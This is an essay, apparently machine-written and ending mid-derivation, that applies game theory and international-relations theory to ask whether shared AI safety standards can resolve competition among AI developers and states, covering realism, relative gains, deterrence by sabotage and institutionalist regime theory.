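# Whether shared safety standards can resolve competing interests among AI developers and states

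## What are the conflicts of interest, and what would it mean to resolve them?

AI safety standards are stated rules or thresholds for building, testing or deploying artificial intelligence (AI) that several parties adopt, whether or not they are legally binding. A standard might list the tests a model must pass before release, or set how soon a company must report an accident. Guides, frameworks and statements of principle on AI have multiplied since about 2016, first at western technology companies and then among governments. Meanwhile, more powerful systems have come out ever faster. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an essay published by Just Security while the European Union was still drafting its AI Act, centres on this contrast.

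Companies compete for customers, capital and a technical lead, and states compete for wealth and security, though nearly all of them say they want AI to be safe. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether common standards could end these conflicts of interest or only limit them. Realists hold that states put security and power first because there is no world government. Institutionalists think that rules and organisations help self-interested parties cooperate by supplying information and giving them more to lose from breaking the rules. Constructivists add that shared ideas can change the interests themselves.

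### What each party wants

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They need revenue to pay for computing power and staff, and they want to be ahead of their rivals, but their leaders also say they want to avoid a disaster. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. A little over three years later it adopted a "capped-profit" form to invest faster in computing and talent. In 2025 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American policy institute RAND, cites him as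 an example of the pressure for speed.

In September 2026, however, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed him. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of the companies already ahead.

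Smaller developers have reason to share that suspicion. Tshilidzi Marwala points out in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) that start-ups often cannot employ the lawyers and compliance specialists that multinationals can hire to handle dozens of regulatory regimes. A small company may oppose a rule because it cannot afford the paperwork, even if it wants safe AI as sincerely as a large company does.

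The United States government wants to keep the technological lead it believes it has. President Donald Trump has proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Successive administrations have also restricted exports and investment to slow strategic competitors. Keeping a general technological lead is a different aim from being first to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every cognitive task). At the end of 2024, the general lead was still Washington's dominant goal, according to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024).

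China's aims are harder to judge from outside. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the country does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. American opponents of a pause point to Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. One company's roadmap is weak evidence of state policy, particularly in China, where the government has shown it will overrule companies. Its campaign against large technology firms between 2020 and 2023 took trillions of dollars off their share value.

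Most states have no frontier developer and mostly follow rules that others write. They hesitate to regulate strictly in case investment moves elsewhere. They also want AI for their own development and resent safety requirements that would put it out of reach, but they would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone. Just Security describes the resulting mismatch, in which those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. The European Union, whose AI Act has since become law, is a partial exception because foreign developers want access to its market.

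### Three conflicts

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, separates races between companies, races between companies with state backing, and races between states. For shared standards, the main difference among these races is whether anyone has authority over the rivals. When two American companies race, each fears that the other will press ahead if it slows down, but Congress could bind both. No one has that authority over the United States and China. A company that falls behind also risks less than a state does, because the company loses money while the state may believe it is losing the ability to defend itself.

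A third conflict sets a developer against the public, or against its own government, and it can arise even when the developer has no rival. The developer collects the profit from a risky release, while other people bear most of the possible damage. In Fudenberg and Koh's mathematical model of two competing companies, a disaster ends both companies' profits, and they lose nothing else. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the companies also counted the losses to society. Two rivals could therefore agree on a safety standard, both keep it, and still run more risk than the public would accept.

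Economists call a benefit a public good if it is open to everyone and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, compare safe AI development with a stable climate and the eradication of disease. A company that delays a release for extra tests bears the cost of the delay, while its competitors and people in other countries share the benefit of lower risk. Each party therefore has a reason to free-ride by letting others pay for safety, and together they spend less on it than they would if they decided jointly.

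Safety is only partly a public good. A developer captures some of the benefit, if only because customers avoid unreliable products. Some safety methods also advance capabilities, so a government may refuse to share them with a rival, and the methods it withholds are no longer a public good. Public goods are also sometimes provided despite free-riding. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", a party with enough resources and enough at stake to provide the good whatever others contribute. A great power might do this for AI by enforcing its own standards. Those standards would probably serve that power's interests first, and Blomquist and colleagues warn that such uncoordinated moves could still contribute to a race.

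The conflicts also overlap. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has stressed actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals", which presents a company's commercial interest as a matter of national rivalry. A strict domestic standard could calm the race among American companies, which could in turn alarm officials who are watching China.

### Kinds of rule, and two kinds of success

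A norm is a shared expectation of proper conduct, which may exist without any written rule. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or a state that no court or regulator is responsible for enforcing. An example between states is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It has political weight but no legal force. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law.

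A safety threshold may start as one laboratory's promise, become part of an International Organization for Standardization specification, and end up in a statute or treaty. United Nations University divides AI governance into international frameworks, national rules and industry standards, and Marwala observes that a safety protocol at a major laboratory can affect practice sooner than a treaty that takes years to negotiate. Measures that take effect quickly therefore tend not to be binding.

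Any of these instruments may resolve a conflict or only manage it. A conflict is resolved when no party would gain by breaking the standard, or wants to, even without a threat of punishment. It is managed when it persists but is contained by monitoring, penalties, payments or bargaining. Drivers, for example, keep to the same side of the road as everyone else for their own sake, and would do so even without police. Speed limits need cameras and fines, because a driver in a hurry gains by ignoring them. A managed conflict can cause no trouble for decades, but it comes back if the monitoring or penalties lapse.

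### Four situations between two parties

The kind of success that is possible depends on what each party gains from each combination of choices. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, uses tables to show these gains. In the tables below, two companies or two states each choose once, without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is Party 1's result and the second is Party 2's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

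Suppose two companies want to exchange reports of accidents with their models and need a common format. Neither cares which format they use.

| | Party 2 uses format X | Party 2 uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Party 1 uses format X** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Party 1 uses format Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a pure coordination problem. Once both companies expect format X, either one would reduce its payoff from 2 to 0 by switching alone, so the standard needs no outside enforcement. Realists and institutionalists both accept this. They disagree about what standards can do in the next three situations.

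Suppose two parties are choosing a shared safety test. Each has built its products around its own test and would save money if that test became the common rule.

| | Party 2 adopts Party 1's test | Party 2 adopts its own test |
|---|---|---|
| **Party 1 adopts its own test** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Party 1 adopts Party 2's test** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This is a distributive conflict, in which both parties prefer any common rule to none but each rule favours a different party. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, illustrate it with two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together in either one than alone in their favourite. Once a common test is in place, parties keep to it without policing, but agreeing on one is difficult. Party 1 expects to gain by insisting on its own test whenever it thinks Party 2 is more than 40% likely to give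 way, and if both reason like this they end up with no common test. In AI, the party whose standard prevails may gain a lot. Abraham and colleagues count influence over standards among the advantages of reaching AGI first, which gives a party one more reason to hurry.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each party chooses either to be cautious by keeping a safety standard or to race by cutting corners to get ahead. A party's payoff is 4 if it races alone, 3 if both are cautious, 2 if both race, and 1 if it is cautious alone.

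| | Party 2 is cautious | Party 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Party 1 is cautious** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Party 1 races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Party 1 does better by racing whether Party 2 is cautious (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). Party 2 faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been cautious. Signing a standard changes none of these payoffs. Each party still gains by breaking the rule it wants the other to keep, which makes this an enforcement problem. Restraint has to come from something outside the payoff table, such as a penalty or the prospect of meeting the same rival again.

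The stag hunt differs only in that the top two results are swapped. If both sides are cautious, each now gets 4, while a side that races alone gets 3. If both race, each still gets 2, and a side that is cautious alone still gets 1. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each could catch a rabbit alone.

| | Party 2 is cautious | Party 2 races |
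|---|---|---|
| **Party 1 is cautious** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Party 1 races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Neither party wants to cheat a partner it trusts. Let *p* be the probability Party 1 assigns to Party 2 being cautious. Caution is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 50%, and caution is better above that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2*p* for caution and 2 + 2*p* for racing, so racing is one point better however trustworthy Party 2 seems.

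*GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI models in such situations, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This classification is debatable, because cutting back on safe practices is one way to race.

### How fear can change the game

Fear of a catastrophe that would strike both sides can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, two countries develop AGI either carefully or at an accelerated pace. The first to succeed receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the careful country still gets there first with probability *x*, which is below one half, and any acceleration costs both countries *c* in added danger. Accelerating against a careful rival pays when

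(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, each country gets 6 when both take care, and a country that accelerates alone gets 8 minus the danger. With a danger of 1, accelerating alone gives 7, which is more than joint care gives, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. With a danger of 3, it gives only 5, so joint care is the best result for both and the game is a stag hunt.

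How much fear of disaster it takes to make caution the better choice depends on what caution means. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the internet forum LessWrong, treats caution as a full pause in which nobody builds superintelligence. The temptation to build alone then disappears once the odds of disaster reach 10%, if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, or 1%, if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The harm of losing the race doesn't affect this calculation, because neither side loses if both stop. A safety standard usually lets development continue with more care, as in the RAND model, so the gap between first and second place still matters. Standards short of a pause may therefore require a greater fear of disaster or a smaller prize for winning. One reader of the post suggested that a leader who hopes superintelligence will spare him ageing and death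 may value victory far more than the post assumes.

The fear also has to be mutual. If one party has the payoffs of the stag hunt and the other those of the prisoner's dilemma, the second will race whatever the first does. The first, foreseeing this, does better to race as well (a payoff of 2 rather than 1). Western developers have gone some way towards stating their fear in public. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But Rendall and colleagues expect that policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence will tend to dismiss it as science fiction.

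Even if both sides fear losing control of a superintelligence, each must believe that the other's fear will lead it to hold back. Katzke and Futerman regard a race to superintelligence as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America holds back. If that government considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as a loss of control, it will build, even though it would prefer that nobody did. Joint caution in a stag hunt meets the definition of a resolved conflict, since neither side would gain by breaking it, but distrust alone can keep the parties from reaching it.

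Katzke and Futerman argue that promises are a weak remedy because no realistic commitment can outweigh a threat to a state's survival. Verification, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, removes the prospect of cheating undetected without changing the payoffs. Companies face a similar problem because they may run their most capable models internally for some time before the public sees them. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes it more tempting to abandon a joint slowdown.

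## Why do realists doubt that standards can settle conflicts between states?

In a stag hunt, distrust can prevent cooperation even when both sides would rather be cautious. Realists think this distrust never goes away between states, because no higher authority can punish a cheat or rescue a victim. They accept that states sign agreements and often keep them, but they think an agreement lasts only while it suits the balance of power, and that its rules do little to change what states want from each other.

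### Fear without a world government

The political scientist Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, derives this view from five assumptions. States have no government above them. Every state has some capacity to hurt others. No state can be certain of another's intentions, which may change. States want above all to survive. They think strategically about how to survive, though they sometimes miscalculate. No single assumption makes states aggressive, but Mearsheimer argues that together they lead states to fear each other, rely on themselves, and seek as much power as they can relative to the rest, since the strongest state is the safest.

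Mearsheimer defines institutions as sets of rules for how states should cooperate and compete, so an international AI safety standard would count as one. Rivals can agree on such rules if the terms roughly match their relative power and both can guard against cheating, as the superpowers did in their Cold War arms treaties. But he thinks the rules themselves do little to change how states behave. He grants that NATO helped to prevent a third world war, but he regards it as a tool of American power and credits the peace to the balance between the two superpowers. Europe's great powers went to war in 1914 despite cooperating a good deal over the previous forty years.

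Mearsheimer asks institutionalists for cases of cooperation that fear of cheating would have prevented without an institution. He finds hardly any. The International Energy Agency, which coordinates oil-consuming countries, failed in the oil crisis of 1979, as the institutionalist Robert Keohane conceded. During the Falklands War, Britain made concessions on the European Community's budget and farm policy, and its partners kept their sanctions on Argentina in return. Lisa Martin credited the Community with making this bargain easier, but Mearsheimer replies that Britain could have struck it without the Community.

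Keohane and Martin answered Mearsheimer in 1995 by asking why governments keep investing in international institutions if these matter as little as he claims. Mearsheimer blames American policymakers' hostility to realism, but that explanation fits poorly with his own assumption that states think strategically. Ruggie (1995) adds that American leaders after the Second World War had institutional aims as well as an interest in the balance of power. They pursued these aims through the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and realists consistently opposed them.

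Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, argues that three of Mearsheimer's five assumptions (uncertainty about intentions, the primacy of survival, and rational leaders) are untenable or too weak to support the theory's conclusions. He objects especially to treating national survival as an absolute goal. Governments trade some security for other things, or they would spend their whole budgets on defence. A government that makes such trades might give up part of its lead in AI to reduce the risk of a disaster.

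### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, analyses situations in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. The others arm in response, and all of them may end up with more weapons and no more safety. This can happen even if no state wants domination, because states cannot be sure of each other's intentions.

Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma varies. States are more likely to cooperate if being exploited would do them little harm and exploiting others would gain them little. It also helps if mutual cooperation is much better than mutual hostility, and if each side expects the other to cooperate. He also distinguished four cases based on two features of military technology, namely whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

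| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell defence from attack** | Most dangerous: even peaceful states have to arm in ways that threaten others | States alarm each other, but can protect themselves without overwhelming their rivals |
| **Outsiders can tell defence from attack** | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggression may still pay | Safest: states can protect themselves and show that they mean no harm |

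AI probably belongs in the top row because it is dual-use, meaning that the same systems serve civilian and military purposes. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own networks or break into someone else's, and the data centre looks the same from outside either way. A standard that required states to declare and explain their largest training runs might reduce the confusion, if others could check the declarations.

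It is less clear whether AI favors attack or defense. If the first state to build superintelligence could disarm its rivals before they caught up, attack would have an enormous advantage. If a lead brought only a temporary edge, or helped defenders as much as attackers, a state could risk waiting to see whether its rival kept to the standard.

### Relative gains

Cheating is only one of the two obstacles to cooperation that Mearsheimer describes. The other is relative gains, or what a state gains compared with its rival. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that institutionalists had overlooked this problem. A state may turn down an agreement that everyone would keep if its rival would gain more from it, because the rival could later use the difference against it. Grieco expressed this as a formula:

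*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*).

In the formula *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), *U* is the agreement's value to the state, *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its rival's gain, and *k* is a positive number that measures how much the state minds the gap between the two gains. Suppose an agreement on AI safety would bring one state a gain of 3 and its rival a gain of 5. If *k* = 2, then *U* = 3 − 2(5 − 3) = −1. Having no agreement is worth 0, so the state refuses, even though the agreement would have made it better off.

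Rearranging the formula shows that the state accepts a deal if *V*/*W* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 2, it must receive more than two-thirds of what its rival receives, or more than 3.33 in this example. A state with *k* close to 0 accepts almost any deal that benefits it, while one with a very high *k* insists on near equality.

Compensation can sometimes make such a deal acceptable. If the rival hands over 0.5 of its gain, the division becomes 3.5 and 4.5, and *U* rises to 3.5 − 2(4.5 − 3.5) = 1.5. The rival still gains 4.5. In an AI agreement, the side that gained more might manage the conflict by sharing computing power or medical applications.

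Concern about the gap also makes restraint harder. In the stag hunt, each side gets 4 if both are cautious, while a side that races alone gets 3 and leaves its cautious rival with 1. Grieco's formula changes the value of racing alone to 3 − *k*(1 − 3), or 3 + 2*k*. When *k* is above 0.5, this exceeds 4 and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Shared fear of a catastrophe doesn't reliably prevent this. A disaster that harmed both sides equally would leave the gap between them unchanged, so a state that cares more about the gap will run a greater risk to get ahead.

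That calculation assumes that a state enjoys being ahead as much as it dislikes being behind. Mearsheimer's "offensive realism" comes close to this, holding that states want as much relative power as they can get. He counts Grieco among the "defensive" realists, who think states mainly want to preserve the existing balance. If only falling behind matters, racing alone is still worth 3 and the game remains a stag hunt. But a cautious state whose rival races now gets 1 − 2*k*, or −3 if *k* = 2. With *k* = 2, a state should be cautious only if it is more than 83% sure its rival will be too, compared with 50% before. On the defensive view, a safety standard could still resolve the conflict, but only between states that trusted each other a great deal.

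### When relative gains stop blocking agreement

Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states worry about relative gains when a rival could use them to attack. If the losses from war would deter every state from starting one, a state can accept a deal that benefits its rival more. Mearsheimer replies that such conditions are rare, because few weapons are clearly defensive. He agrees that nuclear weapons are defensive when each side can destroy the other, but points out that the superpowers still competed intensely for relative advantage.

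The number of states also matters. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, shows mathematically that concern for relative gains can block cooperation between two states but has much less effect when there are more, partly because a state with many potential partners can form a coalition against any rival that grows too strong. Snidal also finds that this concern does much less harm if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. The stag hunt above fits this finding as long as *k* is below 0.5.

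Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions removed the problem of relative gains. According to Mearsheimer, Snidal's model had cooperating states share the gains equally, so no state had to worry about another gaining more. Snidal replied in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange with Grieco and Powell, with a further proof that his main result did not depend on the disputed assumptions. But he had already conceded that relative gains have important consequences when there are only two states, or a few very unequal ones.

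That concession matters for AI because an agreement might include dozens of countries, as in the many-state case Snidal describes, but limits on the most capable models would depend mainly on the United States and China. Chatham House, a British policy institute, reports that the two together spend more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Powell's argument is more useful because it ties the problem to conditions that could change. If defences against AI-enabled attacks improved, each state could worry less about its rival's gains.

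The historical evidence doesn't clearly support the realist explanation. Grieco studied negotiations between the United States and the European Community over non-tariff trade barriers, and found that concern about who gained more affected whether the talks succeeded, while concern about cheating did not. Michael Mastanduno found similar worries in American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. These were allies, and Mearsheimer agrees with Powell that fear for national survival cannot explain their behaviour. He suggests they had an economic motive instead, which was to help their own firms beat foreign ones. Allied governments might therefore quarrel over AI standards even if they don't fear war.

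Keohane later acknowledged paying too little attention to how states divide the gains from cooperation. But he and Martin argued that concern about this division makes institutions more useful, because institutions can provide information about how much each side is gaining. A state has less reason to refuse a deal if it knows the difference in gains is small than if it has to guess.

### Power and the choice of rule

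Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) argues that even when both sides are ready to cooperate and neither plans to cheat, power decides which rule they adopt. Several rules may lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. For two parties choosing a common safety test, for example, payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3) could both lie on the frontier, with each party preferring a different one. Good information and careful monitoring can help the parties reach the frontier, but don't determine which point they choose.

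He compared several kinds of international communications. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), states disagreed about basic principles and some were far stronger than others. No common regime emerged, and the stronger states did as they pleased. States did agree on rules for the radio spectrum, which caused little conflict until the 1970s because every country mainly wanted to avoid a result that was bad for all. Telecommunications followed the same pattern until the 1980s. New technologies then gave some states new interests and more bargaining power, and the rules changed to suit them.

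Krasner writes that every party would have been worse off without the rules. Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, therefore thinks that one could as well call the argument "distributionally sensitive institutionalism" as realism. He reads Krasner as accepting the institutionalists' logic but disputing their emphasis. In practice, Krasner and the institutionalists would expect different things from a technical committee on AI. Krasner's argument implies that a strong state will often get its preferred test adopted, and that others will follow it because a common test is still better than none. Such a settlement could last until new technology shifted the balance of power, which may not take long in AI.

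A blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), takes the argument about division further by comparing states to two people dividing a dollar, where more for one always means less for the other. It argues that any good important enough to fight over can be divided this way, so all gains are relative. This describes disputes over market access or territory well, but it fits AI safety less well because protection from a shared disaster is a public good, which states cannot divide. A safety standard usually combines this shared protection with commercial and military advantages that states have to divide, so they may agree on the danger and still fight over its text.

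### A lead in AI as a strategic advantage

Several writers on AI policy make realist arguments, whether or not they use the name. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that countries that control AI and its supply chains will gain large strategic advantages. They welcome international dialogue on safety, but think the United States would be foolish to accept binding limits on its AI industry. They argue that rivals would use the pause to catch up or pull ahead, and that states break their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake.

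McBride and Thierer raise both of the obstacles that Mearsheimer describes. They argue that verification is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons because inspectors would probably need deep access to models, data and private code, which competing states are unlikely to grant. Better inspection technology could weaken that objection, but it would not remove their worry about relative gains, since the United States might lose its lead even under a treaty that everyone obeyed. They also consider many of the alleged dangers overblown, so a reader who thinks a catastrophe is more likely than they do could accept everything they write about rivalry and still want a treaty.

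Chatham House also regards binding international coordination as difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions, though it treats the lack of governance as a danger. It says the winner of the race would gain a national strategic advantage that rivals could not match. The United States has little reason to accept international limits on its companies when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Chatham House expects that lasting rules may come only after a crisis, once the political damage from doing nothing outweighs the drawbacks of coordination. In Grieco's formula, a crisis could help by making the absolute gains from an agreement look larger, even if states cared as much as before about the gap between their own gains and their rivals'.

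Turbov (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Beyond the AI arms race*, after his research project analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine major international bodies. He found the bodies converging on similar priorities, including data protection, accountability for algorithms, and help for workers, although he had expected rivalry to drive them apart. Their methods differ. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on human officials to approve decisions, while the South-East Asian association ASEAN wants people to be told when AI affects them. Turbov considers agreement on priorities like these durable because it arises from shared problems and does not depend on a broad deal between the United States and China.

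The finding counts against the idea that rivalry makes all common rules impossible, but a realist could accept it. Few of these priorities would require a state to give up a military or technological lead, so relative gains hardly matter. Documents also record what governments say they want, while Mearsheimer's test is what they do when keeping a rule goes against their interests. Turbov's evidence is strongest for subjects such as health, farming and climate adaptation, and weakest for limits on frontier models.

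### Deterrence by sabotage

If states will not trust a common standard, they might restrain each other with threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of this called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project. It might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb data centres. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from making the bid. The strategy also includes keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and strengthening a country's own economy and armed forces.

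The threat of sabotage could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 4 if it races alone and 3 if both sides are cautious. Suppose that successful sabotage would cut the racer's 4 to 1, and that the racer puts the chance of this at *q*. Racing alone is then worth 4 − 3*q* on average, which is less than 3 if *q* is above one-third. Racing is still better than caution against a rival that also races (2 rather than 1), so each side still needs some confidence that the other will be cautious. The threat can manage the conflict at best, because the temptation to race alone would return if a state found a way to hide or protect its data centres.

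Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in 2025 that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone would notice. Sabotage has to happen before the rival's project succeeds, when the project's progress may be hard to see and its purpose open to dispute. A government might strike a harmless project by mistake or miss a dangerous one. It might also hold back for fear of starting a war with a nuclear power, and if its rival expected that, *q* would be low and the threat would fail.

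Deterrence by sabotage would still need something like a safety standard. A threat works best if the other side knows which actions will trigger it, so the rivals would need a shared understanding of what counts as a bid for dominance. They might define it as a training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power, or as letting AI systems carry out AI research without human control. Realists can accept a standard of this kind because it makes each state's threat clear without requiring either to trust the other's good intentions.

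### Companies live under governments

Mearsheimer warns against treating world politics as an economic marketplace, because states that lose can suffer mass killing or even destruction. It would also be a mistake to treat competition between companies as world politics. Two American AI developers can sue each other, sign contracts that a court will enforce, and complain to a regulator, and neither has an army. Two of Mearsheimer's five assumptions, that there is no higher authority and that the rivals can attack each other with armed force, therefore do not hold for companies within one country.

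Some of the realist argument also applies to companies. A company cannot be sure what its rival is developing in private, and it may care about its rival's gains because investors, customers and researchers are drawn to whoever is ahead. But a government can change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth one point more than caution, so a fine of more than one point for racing makes caution the better choice whatever the other company does.

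Governments have trouble using this authority. According to Chatham House, they lack the computing resources, expertise and legal powers to test private models independently. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed 100 million pounds over two years, less than major private laboratories spend in a week. Just Security notes that in 2021 the American government allocated 1.5 billion dollars to non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent about as much on DeepMind alone. A determined state can still prevail, as China did when its campaign against technology companies ended with Alibaba split into six entities. Just Security doubts that Washington or Brussels would accept the consequences of doing the same.

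Companies resemble states more closely when they compete across borders. An American developer and a Chinese one have no common regulator, and each can ask its own government for protection or support. International organisations rarely give companies a seat, and Just Security observes that some companies have used governments as proxies. Rivalry between states also weakens domestic rules, because a government that fears falling behind other states has a reason not to fine its own developers for moving too fast.

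## How do institutionalists say standards make cooperation pay?

Institutionalists see states much as realists do. In their reply to Mearsheimer, Keohane and Martin described their theory as utilitarian and rationalistic, and denied that it aimed to transform international relations. In this theory, governments still cheat when they gain from it, but they gain from it less often once they expect to deal with each other again and have rules that help them see what the others are doing.

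### Cooperation starts from a conflict

*After Hegemony* (Keohane 1984) distinguishes cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each government's selfish policy happens to help the others, so nobody needs an agreement. Cooperation happens only when policies conflict or might conflict and governments adjust them, often under threats as well as promises. Keohane studied trade, money and oil among the rich market economies, and wanted to know whether arrangements founded under American dominance could survive as it faded. He called these arrangements international regimes, meaning the principles, norms, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge on a particular subject. An AI safety standard with a body to monitor it would be a regime in this sense.

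The argument builds on an example in the style of the economist Ronald Coase. Soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry next door. The laundry could dry its washing indoors for $20,000, while the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the law allows the factory to pollute, the laundry can pay it between $10,000 and $20,000 to stop, and both are better off. The example suggests that states can also bargain away the harm they do each other without any institution.

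Keohane argues that Coase's result depends on clear legal liability, perfect information and costless bargaining, none of which exists in world politics. Governments may therefore miss deals that would benefit them all, and they create institutions to supply part of what is missing. A country that fears another's reckless AI project is in the laundry's position, except that it cannot see what the project is doing and has no settled rule about who owes what to whom.

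### What an institution supplies

A rule defines what counts as a breach. Keohane's main example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed world trade before the World Trade Organization. Without it, a discriminatory trade deal would have been a quarrel between a few governments. Under GATT it became a violation that justified retaliation and affected many other trade questions. An AI standard could similarly require notice of every training run above a stated size, so that an undeclared run would be a breach whatever its purpose.

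A precise rule also makes it easier for parties to find ways around it. GATT restricted import quotas, so the United States persuaded exporting countries to accept "voluntary export restraints", which protected American industry without openly breaking the agreement. Keohane took governments' efforts to avoid open violations as a sign that the rules had some force. Similar avoidance would be less reassuring in AI safety, since a developer could keep a training run just under the threshold and still build something dangerous.

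Institutions also make bargaining easier. Governments settle the general rules once, and a permanent secretariat gives them a place to meet and someone to mediate. When an institution covers several subjects, negotiators can also trade a concession on one for a gain on another. This is harder when each subject belongs to a different ministry, because the ministry that would lose from the trade has little reason to agree. An AI institution that covered both safety tests and access to computing power could offer access in return for tests.

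Keohane considers information the most important service of all. He borrows the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not. Buyers therefore offer less, and owners of good cars may not get a fair price. Governments likewise put less trust in promises from partners whose internal workings they cannot see. American officials often complain that Washington leaks secrets, but Keohane thinks this openness makes American commitments easier to believe. A state that keeps inspectors out of its AI laboratories may therefore miss out on agreements it would have kept.

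Finally, institutions help governments form reputations, because other governments can compare their conduct with a stated rule. Keohane imagines a government whose manufacturers of nuts and bolts demand import quotas. Quotas might benefit the government if nothing else were at stake, but by breaking the rule against them it could lose foreign markets for its semiconductors. Even without specific retaliation, it would find later agreements harder to get.

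He relies on reputation partly because retaliation had worked poorly. By the time he wrote, governments had invoked GATT's retaliation provisions only once, without success. But a state known for breaking human rights agreements might still be a trustworthy partner on aviation safety, so it is uncertain how much breaching an AI standard would hurt a government's reputation in other areas.

### Why the future restrains a cheat

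In 1985 Robert Axelrod and Keohane identified three conditions that affect cooperation without a central authority: how far the parties' interests overlap, how much they care about the future, and how many of them there are. The effect of the second can be calculated for the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier if the two parties now play it repeatedly, with no fixed end. In each round, a party's payoff is *T* (4) for racing against a cautious rival, *R* (3) when both are cautious, and *P* (2) when both race.

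The discount factor *δ* (delta), a number between 0 and 1, measures what a point in the next round is worth today. It is low if a party is impatient or thinks the dealings may end soon. If there is a 70% chance of another round, for instance, *δ* is at most 0.7.

Suppose each party keeps the safety standard until it sees the other break it, and then races for ever. Keeping the standard brings *R* in every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) in total. A cheat gets *T* once and *P* in every later round. Keeping the standard is at least as good if

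*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

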